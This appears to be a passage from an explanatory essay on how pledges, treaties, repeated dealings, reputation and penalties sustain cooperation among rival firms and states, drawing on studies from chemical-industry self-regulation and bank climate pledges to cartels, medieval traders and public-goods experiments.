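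*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using the toxic emissions reports that US plants must file with the government. It covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size making the same kind of product.

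Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected, belonged to a dirtier branch of the industry, or were larger or better known. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as insurance. After an accident, a member could say that it had followed accepted practice, and as long as outsiders could not see how each firm performed, a poor performer looked much like a good one. The firms with the most to hide therefore had the most reason to join, which economists call adverse selection.

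Because of this selection, a simple comparison of pollution levels would be unfair to Responsible Care, as in the second case in the table. But non-members also did better on changes in emissions. After the programme began, their annual cuts deepened by about 11 percentage points, while members' cuts deepened by only about 2 points. Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to other plants of the same size and type, even after King and Lenox allowed for the dirtiest firms usually finding it easiest to improve.

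The evidence rules out fairly well the result the association had hoped for, in which members improved faster than other firms, but it does not establish that the programme made members worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. However, that test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, a period in which membership in the sample grew from 130 to 160 firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. And the programme may have led non-members to improve by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to them, in which case comparing the two groups hides a real benefit.

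Meanwhile, the chemical industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50%. That figure alone would make Responsible Care look very successful.

The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, later changed the programme. Its representative Terry Yosie responded to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), pointing out that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. Members could no longer rely entirely on self-assessment. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether outside certification reduced pollution. An auditor can confirm that a firm runs the system it claims to run, but unless the standard also limits emissions, the firm can pass the audit and pollute as much as before.

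### The banks' net-zero alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, set up in 2021 with United Nations backing, looked stricter than Responsible Care. Its members promised to bring their lending and investment into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. They had 18 months to set targets for 2030 or sooner, starting with the sectors where they could make the most difference, and four years to have a third party validate the targets. They also had to publish their progress, and a bank that did not could lose its membership. It was unclear whether a bank that reported but missed its targets would face any consequences.

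*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used confidential European Central Bank records to examine how joining the alliance affected lending. Of 331 banking groups, 34 had joined. As in the chemical industry, the firms that signed were those most responsible for the problem. Members had average assets of €446 billion, against about €30 billion for the rest, and before the alliance existed they had lent a larger share of their money to mining, including coal, oil and gas (1.39% against 0.47%).

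After joining the pledge, banks cut their lending to the sectors they had targeted by about 20%, Sastry and colleagues report in the central bank's edition of their paper. But loans also fall when borrowers want less credit, so they compared the change in members' lending to targeted sectors, relative to their other lending, with the same change at banks that had not joined. Some tests also compared loans from different banks to the same borrower in the same year, which removes most of the effect of that borrower's demand. These comparisons showed no clear difference between members and non-members. Sastry and colleagues can rule out, with 95% confidence, that the pledge reduced lending to targeted sectors by more than 2.6%.

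Sastry and colleagues also looked for evidence to support banks' common argument that they can do more good by staying with polluting customers and pressing them to change. Firms that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets, and their officially verified emissions did not fall significantly. Members did not increase their financing of renewable power any faster than other banks. Members' reputations did improve, with their environmental score from MSCI, a ratings company, rising by an average of 0.77 on a ten-point scale after they joined.

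Kacperczyk and Peydró, and separately Green and Vallee, did find that banks with climate commitments lent less to large polluters. They studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one big borrower. These loans make up less than 15% of the lending in the European records, so the studies may disagree partly because they cover different kinds of lending. Banks may also have been more careful with the loans that outsiders could see most easily. The weak point of Sastry and colleagues' study is its short time span, since a factory that borrows to install cleaner equipment may not cut its emissions for years.

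The Net-Zero Banking Alliance ceased operations too soon to show its long-run effect. At its peak it had nearly 150 members. It began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election promising more oil and gas production (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Some US lawmakers also alleged that membership broke antitrust rules (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025). Banks left first in the United States, then in Canada (ESG Dive, 2025).

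The remaining members first tried loosening the terms. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on climate action* describes a vote to relax the requirement that members align with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on climate change. In August 2025 the steering group proposed ending membership altogether. UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted the alliance, called this the best way to keep supporting banks. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025, leaving its guidance online for any bank to use.

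Banks have since weakened their individual promises as well. In October 2026 the TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, reviewed 36 large banks in *State of the Banking Transition 2026*. Over three years they had reduced their climate ambitions overall, and some had cancelled commitments. None of the banks assessed throughout those years set a new 2030 target in 2026. These are changes in banks' promises, which, if Sastry and colleagues are right, were only loosely connected to their lending. Still, the episode shows how little held the alliance together. Joining had improved a bank's rating and required almost nothing of it, and when membership became a political liability, the bank could simply leave.

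### Which treaties achieve their aims

Unlike pledges, treaties bind governments in law, but most have no penalty for breaking them, so in practice many work much like pledges. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties work. They screened about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine. Together these covered 53 treaties.

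*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their parties intended. The review found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security. Such an average can hide individual successes, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, which its parties backed with trade restrictions. For many treaties, there was also too little good research to show an effect either way.

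Outside trade and finance, Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement was the only feature within negotiators' control that was associated with better results. Treaties with enforcement can impose financial sanctions on a country or expel it for breaking the terms. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that publicity alone will make governments keep their commitments. Selection could explain part of the result, because governments are more willing to accept sanctions when they already intend to comply, so treaties with enforcement may attract more compliant members. Researchers cannot assign penalties to treaties at random, so the review shows that enforcement and success are correlated but not how much enforcement contributes to success.

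The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is the review's most worrying case. Joining it was associated with worse human rights practices and an increase in child labour. A promise to protect children is unlikely to have caused this directly. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. If so, the convention resembles Responsible Care, where the worst performers had the most to gain from joining.

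Studies that measured a treaty's effect from the moment of signing found larger effects than those that started later. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports that the effects were much smaller at ratification, when a country formally accepts the treaty, and that there were none when it came into legal force. Hoffman and Poirier attribute the early effects to the attention and contact between governments that negotiation brings. If they are right, treaties resemble the appeals to students and households, which worked best at first. Alternatively, governments may tend to sign treaties when they are already changing course, in which case signing did not cause the change.

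Among the treaties in the review, trade agreements come closest to working without formal penalties. As Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they worked whether or not they included an enforcement mechanism. A newer meta-analysis, *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, supports the general finding that trade agreements work, though it covers the World Trade Organization, which does have a system for settling disputes. Across 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, the average effect on trade was positive, but the estimates varied widely in size and sometimes in direction.

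Reciprocity probably sustains trade agreements. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that countries in a trade agreement exchange concessions, so each has a direct interest in whether the others keep their word. An exporter notices a new tariff quickly, and its government can respond by withdrawing a concession of its own. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, so if one government mistreats its prisoners, the others lose nothing themselves and have no concession to withdraw.

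### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

Firms have also restrained one another through an association that could not itself order them to stop. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants and raise safety standards. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

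The chemical industry had tried peer pressure too. Its association held thousands of meetings a year, where leading firms could identify laggards and press them to improve. King and Lenox point to differences between the two industries. There were fewer nuclear operators, so they could watch one another more easily. Government regulation also dampened competition between them, so spending on safety put them at less of a disadvantage.

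The nuclear operators also faced a powerful regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute usually kept its inspections private, but it twice showed its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses the plants. The commission could then do its own inspection, and in one of the two cases it ordered a shutdown.

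## Repeated dealings and reputation

The prospect of retaliation can make rivals cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma even if they care only about their own payoffs. It also seems to hold trade agreements together. It works when the future loss from retaliation is greater than the immediate gain from defecting, which a short calculation can check.

### Calculating whether restraint pays

Suppose two firms choose in every round whether to pay for safeguards, with the same payoffs as before. A lone defector earns T = 3, while each firm earns R = 2 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. Both firms follow a rule game theorists call Grim, which means they cooperate until one defects and then defect forever.

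Firms give later rounds less weight than the present one because they are impatient and the rivalry may end. The continuation weight, δ, combines both effects. A firm that values next year's profit at 95% of this year's, and sees a 10% chance that the rivalry will end before then, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

A firm that always cooperates earns R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). A firm that defects now earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

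R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a defector gains in a round when its rival still cooperates, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the rival responds. For the two firms, the threshold is 1/2. If the lone defector earned 6 instead of 3, the threshold would be 4/5.

This assumes that the rival notices at once. If it takes k rounds to find out and respond, the defector earns T for k rounds, and the condition becomes

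δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

| Rounds before rivals respond (k) | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

A firm gives a payoff k rounds away a weight of δ^k, so in this example it will cooperate only if it values money on the day its rival responds at least half as much as money today. With a δ of 0.7 a year, it would resist defecting if its rival would find out after one year (0.7), but not if the defection would stay hidden for two (0.49). Inspection that halves this lag helps even if the firms are no more patient than before, whereas meeting more often does not help if defections take just as long to detect.

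### Many possible equilibria

Meeting the condition makes lasting cooperation possible, but both firms always defecting remains an equilibrium at every discount factor δ. If a firm expects its rival to defect in every round, cooperating earns it 0 instead of 1 in that round and does not raise its later payoffs.

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough, any feasible set of payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could secure alone (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). That includes lopsided bargains. Suppose the two firms both cooperate in two of every three rounds, and in the third A defects while B cooperates. A then averages 2.33 per round and B averages 1.33. B may put up with this because it would earn only 1 per round if the arrangement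 collapsed. Rivals who deal repeatedly therefore still have to bargain over which arrangement to adopt, like Demski's two friends choosing a pub.

Repetition also turns the prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt, as Demski argues. Suppose a rival will either follow Grim or always defect. With the two firms' payoffs, a firm does better by following Grim if the chance that its rival does too is above (1 − δ)/δ. That threshold is 100% when δ is 1/2, 50% at 2/3, 33% at 3/4, and only 11% at 0.9. A promise that would persuade nobody in a single round may therefore be enough when the firms expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time.

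### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters create a continuation weight by having a computer continue the game after each round with a known probability δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers that used this method or, for comparison, single-round games. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants, who each played a series of games. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round.

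| Could cooperation last? | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, δ is below the threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Yes, δ is at or above it | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Yes, and it pays even if the rival is only 50% likely to cooperate | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The threshold predicts fairly well when cooperation will collapse, but above it only about half of the participants cooperated. Among the experiments with a δ of 0.9, the cooperation rate in the seventh game ranged from 30% to 87%. It was 70% in the experiment with the same payoffs as the two firms.

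Fear of cooperating alone explains much of this variation. In one experiment with a δ of 3/4, cooperation could last in theory, but a lone cooperator lost eight times as much in a round as joint cooperation would have gained. Counting that gain as 1, Grim earned 2 more over an average game than always defecting did against another Grim player, but 8 less against a player who always defected. By Askell and colleagues' rule, a player had to be 80% sure that the other would follow Grim, and very few cooperated. Rivals can therefore improve their chances of cooperating by limiting what a betrayed cooperator loses, as well as by reducing what a defector gains.

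The prospect of future rounds increased cooperation much more among experienced players. In 1978 Roth and Murnighan let each participant play one game at each probability of another round, and found that raising that probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increased cooperation only from 19% to 36%. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that after fifteen games with the same payoffs, the increase would have been from 20% to 81%. Real rivals rarely get that much practice, so results from experienced players may overstate cooperation in a new industry.

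Most participants seem to have cooperated for the sake of later rounds. When Dreber and colleagues asked players why they cooperated, the main reason they gave was to earn the most points in the long run. Generosity in a separate test predicted cooperation only in games where δ was too low for selfish players to cooperate. Repetition can therefore restrain actors whom a moral appeal would not persuade.

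The most common strategies were Grim, constant defection, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat lets a pair recover after a defection, which matters when a player can mistake an accident for a defection.

### When evidence is noisy

Cartels show this difficulty clearly. Their members agree to produce less to raise prices, which harms customers, but each member is tempted to cheat just as in any other social dilemma. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has overproduced, or only that demand is weak.

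In one model of collusion, firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all return to competition for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. No firm cheats in equilibrium, and each can work out that the others haven't. But weak demand still sometimes sets off a price war, and the firms have to go through with it. If they excused a low price because they trusted one another, each would gain by overproducing later.

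A variation on the two-firm example shows how false alarms reduce the gains from cooperation. Suppose δ is 0.9, a defection always sets off an alarm, and a false alarm occurs in 5% of the rounds in which both firms cooperate. Under Grim, the first false alarm ends cooperation permanently, and the firms average 1.69 a round instead of 2. If they defect for only two rounds after each alarm, they average 1.92, and cheating is still unprofitable. One round of punishment is too short to deter cheating. The best response to unreliable evidence is the shortest punishment that still deters cheating, applied even when the accused is probably innocent.

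Green and Porter suggest that American railways in the 1880s fit their theory, in which price wars can start without anyone cheating. In a numerical example based roughly on estimates for that cartel, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 and found statistical evidence that the railways switched between collusion and competition. Ellison (1994) re-examined the cartel and found some support for the theory. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) trace the cartel's unstable periods to mistaken expectations about grain prices in New York, which is also consistent with the theory.

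People in experiments often allow for errors without being told to. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had a computer reverse each player's choice with a probability of 1/8 in most of their games. Strategies that waited before punishing, or that returned to cooperation afterwards, accounted for 74% of play, compared with 47% when there were no errors.

Cooperation is harder when each side sees only its own evidence, because a player who punishes may look like the one who defected. In a study with only 16 participants, the computer sometimes spoiled the payoffs. Players cooperated in 68% of choices when they learned afterwards that it had done so, and in 21% when they did not. A larger experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues found a much smaller difference. When 10% of the reports about the other player were wrong, 73% of players opened by cooperating if both saw the same reports, and 61% did if each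 saw only their own. Rivals who can share evidence about a suspected breach probably find it easier to cooperate, though the evidence comes from very few studies.

### Reputation among changing partners

Many actors deal with a series of different partners. A cheat who never planned to return loses little when the victim refuses to deal again, so the penalty has to come from the next partner.

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) show in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* when reputation can keep traders honest. Suppose traders change partners every round, and each knows whether the new partner broke the rules in the previous round. Traders who follow the rules cheat a partner who broke them, and a trader who fails to do this is cheated too. With the two firms' payoffs, honesty is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for two firms that meet every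 round. But if traders never meet twice and know nothing about each other's past, they all cheat at every opportunity, however patient they are.

Keeping everyone informed about everyone is expensive. Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the Champagne fairs, great trading fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries, where merchants often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later. If the goods turned out to be bad, the seller might be far away, beyond the reach of any judge at the fair. In their model, a private judge with no power to force anybody solves the problem by keeping a record:

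1. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has ignored an earlier judgment.
2. The two merchants trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant who was cheated can appeal, at a further cost, but only if he paid the fee beforehand.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages, which the cheat can pay or ignore.
5. The judge records any unpaid damages, and merchants who consult the record no longer trade honestly with the offender.

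A cheat pays what the judge orders because a single unpaid judgment would end all his future honest trade. The judge hears appeals only from merchants who looked up their trading partner. Without this rule, a selfish merchant would leave the expense of the lookup to others, because it mainly protects other merchants by deterring cheating. The rule gives each merchant a private reason to pay for the lookup.

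The damages must cancel the gain from cheating and cover the victim's cost of appealing, yet be small enough for the cheat to prefer paying. Measure everything in units of the profit on one honest trade, and let Q be the fee and D the total cost to the cheat of paying damages. Cheats pay up when

(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ D.

If cheating brings an extra profit of 1, D must be at least 1. The condition then gives the familiar threshold of 1/2 when information is free, and 2/3 when the fee takes half the profit of every honest trade. The system can therefore support honest trade even when it is expensive to run, provided merchants trade often enough.

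The fairs may not have worked this way. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie find that public institutions enforced contracts there and that the fairs' success depended on the authorities' policies. If they are right, the model still explains how a record can discipline strangers, but the fairs are poor evidence that private records were enough on their own.

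Laboratory evidence suggests that people cooperate more when they have information about particular people. Duffy and Ochs used payoffs equivalent to the two firms' and a δ of 0.9. When players met anonymous, randomly chosen partners from a group of 6 or 14, cooperation soon fell to the level of single-round games, although in theory it could have survived. Camera and Casari found more cooperation in groups of four. By the end of their experiment, players who could see who had done what cooperated significantly more than players who saw the group's actions without names.

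In that experiment, players cooperated 89% of the time with someone who had just cooperated with another member of the group, and 62% of the time with someone who had just defected against another member. When the same two players met again, the figures were 96% and 40%. People punish wrongs done to others, but less reliably than wrongs done to themselves, so a rival that counts on third parties to respond should expect a weaker response than its own.

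### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example of collective reputation is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the 11th century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could steal the proceeds or lie about the price. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, argues that agents stayed honest mainly because an agent who cheated one member of the group risked losing the business of every member.

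One of Greif's examples is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a fellow trader's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with Abūn, who wrote that nobody would become his partner. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this reading and say that none of Greif's examples proves that the coalition he describes existed. They argue that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements, and that some also relied on a network of trusted associates with no clear membership.

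Part of the dispute is over a reference to a "court" in Abūn's letter. Edwards and Ogilvie took it to mean a court of law, while Greif says the original term, *majlis*, meant any place where people gathered. He adds that the works Edwards and Ogilvie cite mention only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. They consider the surviving papers too unrepresentative to measure how much the traders relied on the law. *Making Reputation Work* (Goldberg 2011) describes the same traders as a group whose power helped with enforcement, but in a rather different way from Greif's account.

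Greif and his critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, disagree less than the tone of their debate suggests. Greif accepts that the Maghribi traders used courts, which settled some disputes, helped define misconduct and made it public. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that reputation mattered. Neither side claims that the traders relied on reputation alone, so their case does not prove that reputation can replace formal institutions.

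### Signs that reputation will fail

Cooperation is at risk when everyone knows which round will be the last. A selfish player defects in the final round because there is no future cooperation to protect. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. People do not usually reason that far back, and in experiments of known length they often cooperate at first. But a review by Embrey and colleagues, which Dal Bó and Fréchette cite, found that cooperation always fell close to zero by the last round. A firm that plans to leave the market is near its last round even if the industry continues, and so is a manager about to retire. An agreement with a fixed end date has the same weakness unless the parties expect to renew it.

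Newcomers and anonymous actors have little reputation to lose. Medieval merchants formed guilds partly to protect themselves against foreign traders who might never return. Anyone who can come back under a new name, as some AI agents may be able to, can also escape a bad reputation. An established company could lose a great deal if its name became worthless, while a shell company might lose almost nothing.

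When evidence of cheating arrives slowly, cooperation needs a higher δ, as the detection-lag formula shows. When the evidence is ambiguous, people can punish the innocent. Abūn eventually cleared his name, but by Goldberg's account, which Greif quotes, he had little success in rebuilding his network. Victims may also say nothing, because reporting a cheat takes effort and mostly helps other people. The damages the medieval judge awarded gave victims a reason to come forward, and a reputation system that offers them nothing will miss many breaches.

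Repetition helps least when a single defection might win the whole contest. Suppose that a firm that defects alone has a chance q of pulling so far ahead that it earns 3 in every later round, whatever its rival does. Otherwise its rival responds as Grim prescribes. Cooperation then pays only if

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − q)).

The threshold is still 1/2 when there is no chance of a permanent lead. It rises to 2/3 with a 25% chance and to 1 with a 50% chance, at which point even a very patient firm would defect. An AI developer is in this position if it believes the first company to reach some capability will stay ahead for good. Evidence that such a lead would soon disappear might change its calculation, but years of good relations with its rivals will not.

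## Penalties

A penalty is a loss that peers or an authority impose on an actor after it defects. It can deter actors who have no future cooperation to lose, such as a firm about to leave the market. In the two-firm table, an expected penalty of more than 1 exceeds the gain from defecting, so cooperation is the better choice even if the firms meet only once and neither trusts the other.

### How large a penalty must be

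The economist Gary Becker laid the basis for the modern theory of penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his approach, potential offenders compare what they would gain with what they expect to lose. If G is the gain, p the chance that a penalty follows and F its size, defecting does not pay when

p × F > G.

Suppose a firm could save 10 million by skipping safeguards.

| Chance of a penalty | Penalty must exceed |
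|---|---|
| 10% | 100 million |
| 25% | 40 million |
| 50% | 20 million |
| 80% | 12.5 million |

If the authority also confiscates the 10 million, each of these fines can be 10 million smaller. A delayed fine has to be larger. A firm with a δ of 0.9 a year values a fine due in three years at 73% of its size, so at a 25% chance the fine must exceed about 55 million instead of 40 million.

Studies of crime mostly find that the probability of punishment deters more than its severity does. This weakens the case for huge fines and rare inspections, which look like the cheapest way to meet Becker's condition because raising a fine costs almost nothing, while raising the chance of detection takes inspectors. Officials may also hesitate to impose a very harsh penalty because it does great damage when it falls on an innocent party. And if a small breach already carries the maximum penalty, a firm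 that has committed one faces no further penalty for a large one.

Some offenders cannot pay the full fine. A firm worth 15 million can lose no more than that, so a 25% chance of a 40 million fine has an expected cost of only 3.75 million, rather than 10 million. To deter the firm with fines alone, the authority would have to catch it at least two times in three. Otherwise it needs another penalty, such as revoking the firm's licence.

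Inspection is worth paying for only up to a point. According to the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics, Becker argued that since both crime and fighting crime are costly, the best policy minimises their combined cost and leaves some offences undeterred. By the same reasoning, heavy spending on inspection is justified when a single offence could cause a disaster.

A penalty too small to deter defection in a single round can still help sustain cooperation when two firms deal repeatedly. Suppose each defection brings an expected penalty of 0.5. A lone defector then earns 2.5 and two defectors earn 0.5 each, so the δ needed for lasting cooperation falls from 1/2 to 1/4. But a firm that is sure of gaining a permanent lead by defecting also earns 1 more in every later round. With a δ of 0.9, that lead is worth 10 in total, so the expected penalty must be ten times as large as the one needed to offset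 a single round's gain. Once it has the lead, the firm may also be hard to punish.

### When peers impose the penalties

Rivals often have no authority above them that could fine them. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people would penalise one another instead. They put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 while the group received 1.6 in total. The students played ten rounds without penalties and ten with them, in varying order.

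In the version with penalties, players saw what each member had contributed and could then assign punishment points. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. Because everyone knew which round was the last, theory predicts that selfish players would never pay to punish.

| Average contribution out of 20 | No penalties, all rounds | Penalties, all rounds | No penalties, last round | Penalties, last round |
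|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions stayed high even in the last round, when cooperation that rests only on future dealings usually collapses. Players chose their contributions first and could be punished afterwards, so the threat still applied. Players received more punishment points the further their contributions fell below the average of the other members. In fixed groups, punished players who had given less than the maximum gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average.

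In round 1, groups of students earned about 40% less with penalties than without, because they punished heavily and had not yet raised their contributions much. Fixed groups earned more with penalties from round 4, and reshuffled groups only from round 9. By the last round, they earned about 20% and 10% more, respectively. Peer punishment is therefore a poor tool for short relationships, because people spend the early rounds making the threat believable.

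People who dislike fines may prefer to join a group without them. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this with 84 students in populations of 12. In each of 30 rounds, the students chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without these options. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the target 1.

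Only 37% of the students chose the group with sanctions at first, and they earned less than the others in that round. By the last round, 93% were in the group with sanctions. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the 52 they would earn if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished. The few in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. They were mostly free riders, so the gap between the groups exaggerates the effect of the sanctions. But the group with sanctions still gained, because students earn only 40 each when nobody contributes.

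Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The results from five laboratories met all of their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% of participants ended up in the group with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw, members of that group did not earn significantly more than the other participants. The experiment does not separate the effect of punishments from that of rewards.

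### Who pays for punishing

Punishing a free rider is itself a contribution to the common good, and group members can leave it to someone else. Theorists call this the second-order problem. In the Zurich game, suppose a player spends 4 tokens punishing a free rider, who then contributes 4.6 more tokens in every later round. The punisher earns an extra 1.84 tokens a round and needs three rounds to recover the cost. The other two members earn the same extra amount without spending anything. If the groups change every round, the punisher recovers nothing.

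Some people punish anyway, apparently out of anger. When Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other students how they would feel towards a member who gave 2 francs while the rest gave between 14 and 18, the median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of anger. But most people leave punishment to others. About 22% of high contributors punished low ones in the 2006 experiment, and between 16% and 30% did in the seven replications. Rival organisations may punish even less reliably, because a manager who spends money on punishing a competitor has to justify the expense to shareholders.

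One solution is for members to pay into a common enforcement fund before anyone defects. But members can still leave others to pay, and in laboratory games such funds tend to emerge only when those who do not pay are punished too. A compulsory membership fee solves this problem, provided that membership is worth more than the fee.

A group can also leave punishment to a single enforcer. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023), in *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*, explain that a central authority prevents several people from punishing the same offence, leaves less room for retaliation and does not depend on volunteers. They cite an experiment in which participants given the choice preferred central to peer punishment. However, Becker's condition also applies to the enforcer, who will drop cases if each one is a burden and brings little benefit.

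Ostrom's studies of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems found a mixture of these solutions. In the arrangements that lasted, monitors were either users themselves or accountable to users, and sometimes kept part of the fines. Penalties were graduated, starting with a small fine for a first offence and rising for serious or repeated breaches, up to exclusion. A small first penalty shows offenders that others are watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. It also does little harm when the offence was a mistake.

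Graduated penalties stop repeat offenders better than they deter first offences. Suppose a breach gains 10, monitors catch half of all breaches, and the fine is 5 the first time and 40 after that. A selfish member profits by cheating until caught, which takes two breaches on average and yields 15 after the fine. The next breach would bring an expected fine of 20 for a gain of 10, so the cheating stops. A fishery can absorb a few such episodes, but graduated penalties are unsuitable where one breach could cause a disaster or win the contest.

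### Punishing the cooperators

Members who can punish free riders can also punish contributors. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a game much like the Zurich one. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher.

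| City | Average contribution without penalties | Average contribution with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Boston and Melbourne punished free riders and almost nobody else, while students in Muscat and Athens punished high contributors about as much as low ones. Penalties did not significantly increase cooperation in five of the 16 cities, and students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90).

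Revenge explains part of this. Across all the cities, players who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but they could guess that high contributors had. Some players may also want to come out ahead of the others, or resent people whose generosity makes the rest look bad.

Antisocial punishment was stronger in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal penalties work best alongside good formal institutions, so they may fail where a substitute for those institutions is needed. The experiment covered 16 groups of students, too few to show which national characteristic matters. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, a meta-analysis, similarly found that punishment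 raises cooperation more in societies where people trust one another.

Rules can limit the misuse of penalties. A group can agree on a standard and forbid penalties against anyone who meets it. It can also keep people with a grudge from deciding who is penalized. In one experiment, antisocial punishment, which targets people who cooperate, virtually disappeared when judges decided on the sanctions.

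### Penalties that cost more than they gain

Even well-aimed penalties reduce the wealth of both the punisher and the target. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) measured when the benefit of punishment exceeds its cost in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and the price of punishing, and collected 147,618 decisions from 7,100 online participants. They tested each set of rules both with and without punishment.

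On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully. The effect on earnings varied greatly with the rules. In a second wave of experiments, which repeated each set of rules 8 to 12 times, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of rules and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 under another.

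Communication between players was more than three times as important as any other feature in predicting how well a group would do with punishment. Talking may let members agree on what deserves a penalty and who should impose it, as in Ostrom's commons games, where penalties without talk left groups worse off. A longer game helped only when players could talk. The cost of punishing and the damage it did to the target hardly mattered, although Alsobay and colleagues warn this may partly reflect limits of their statistical model.

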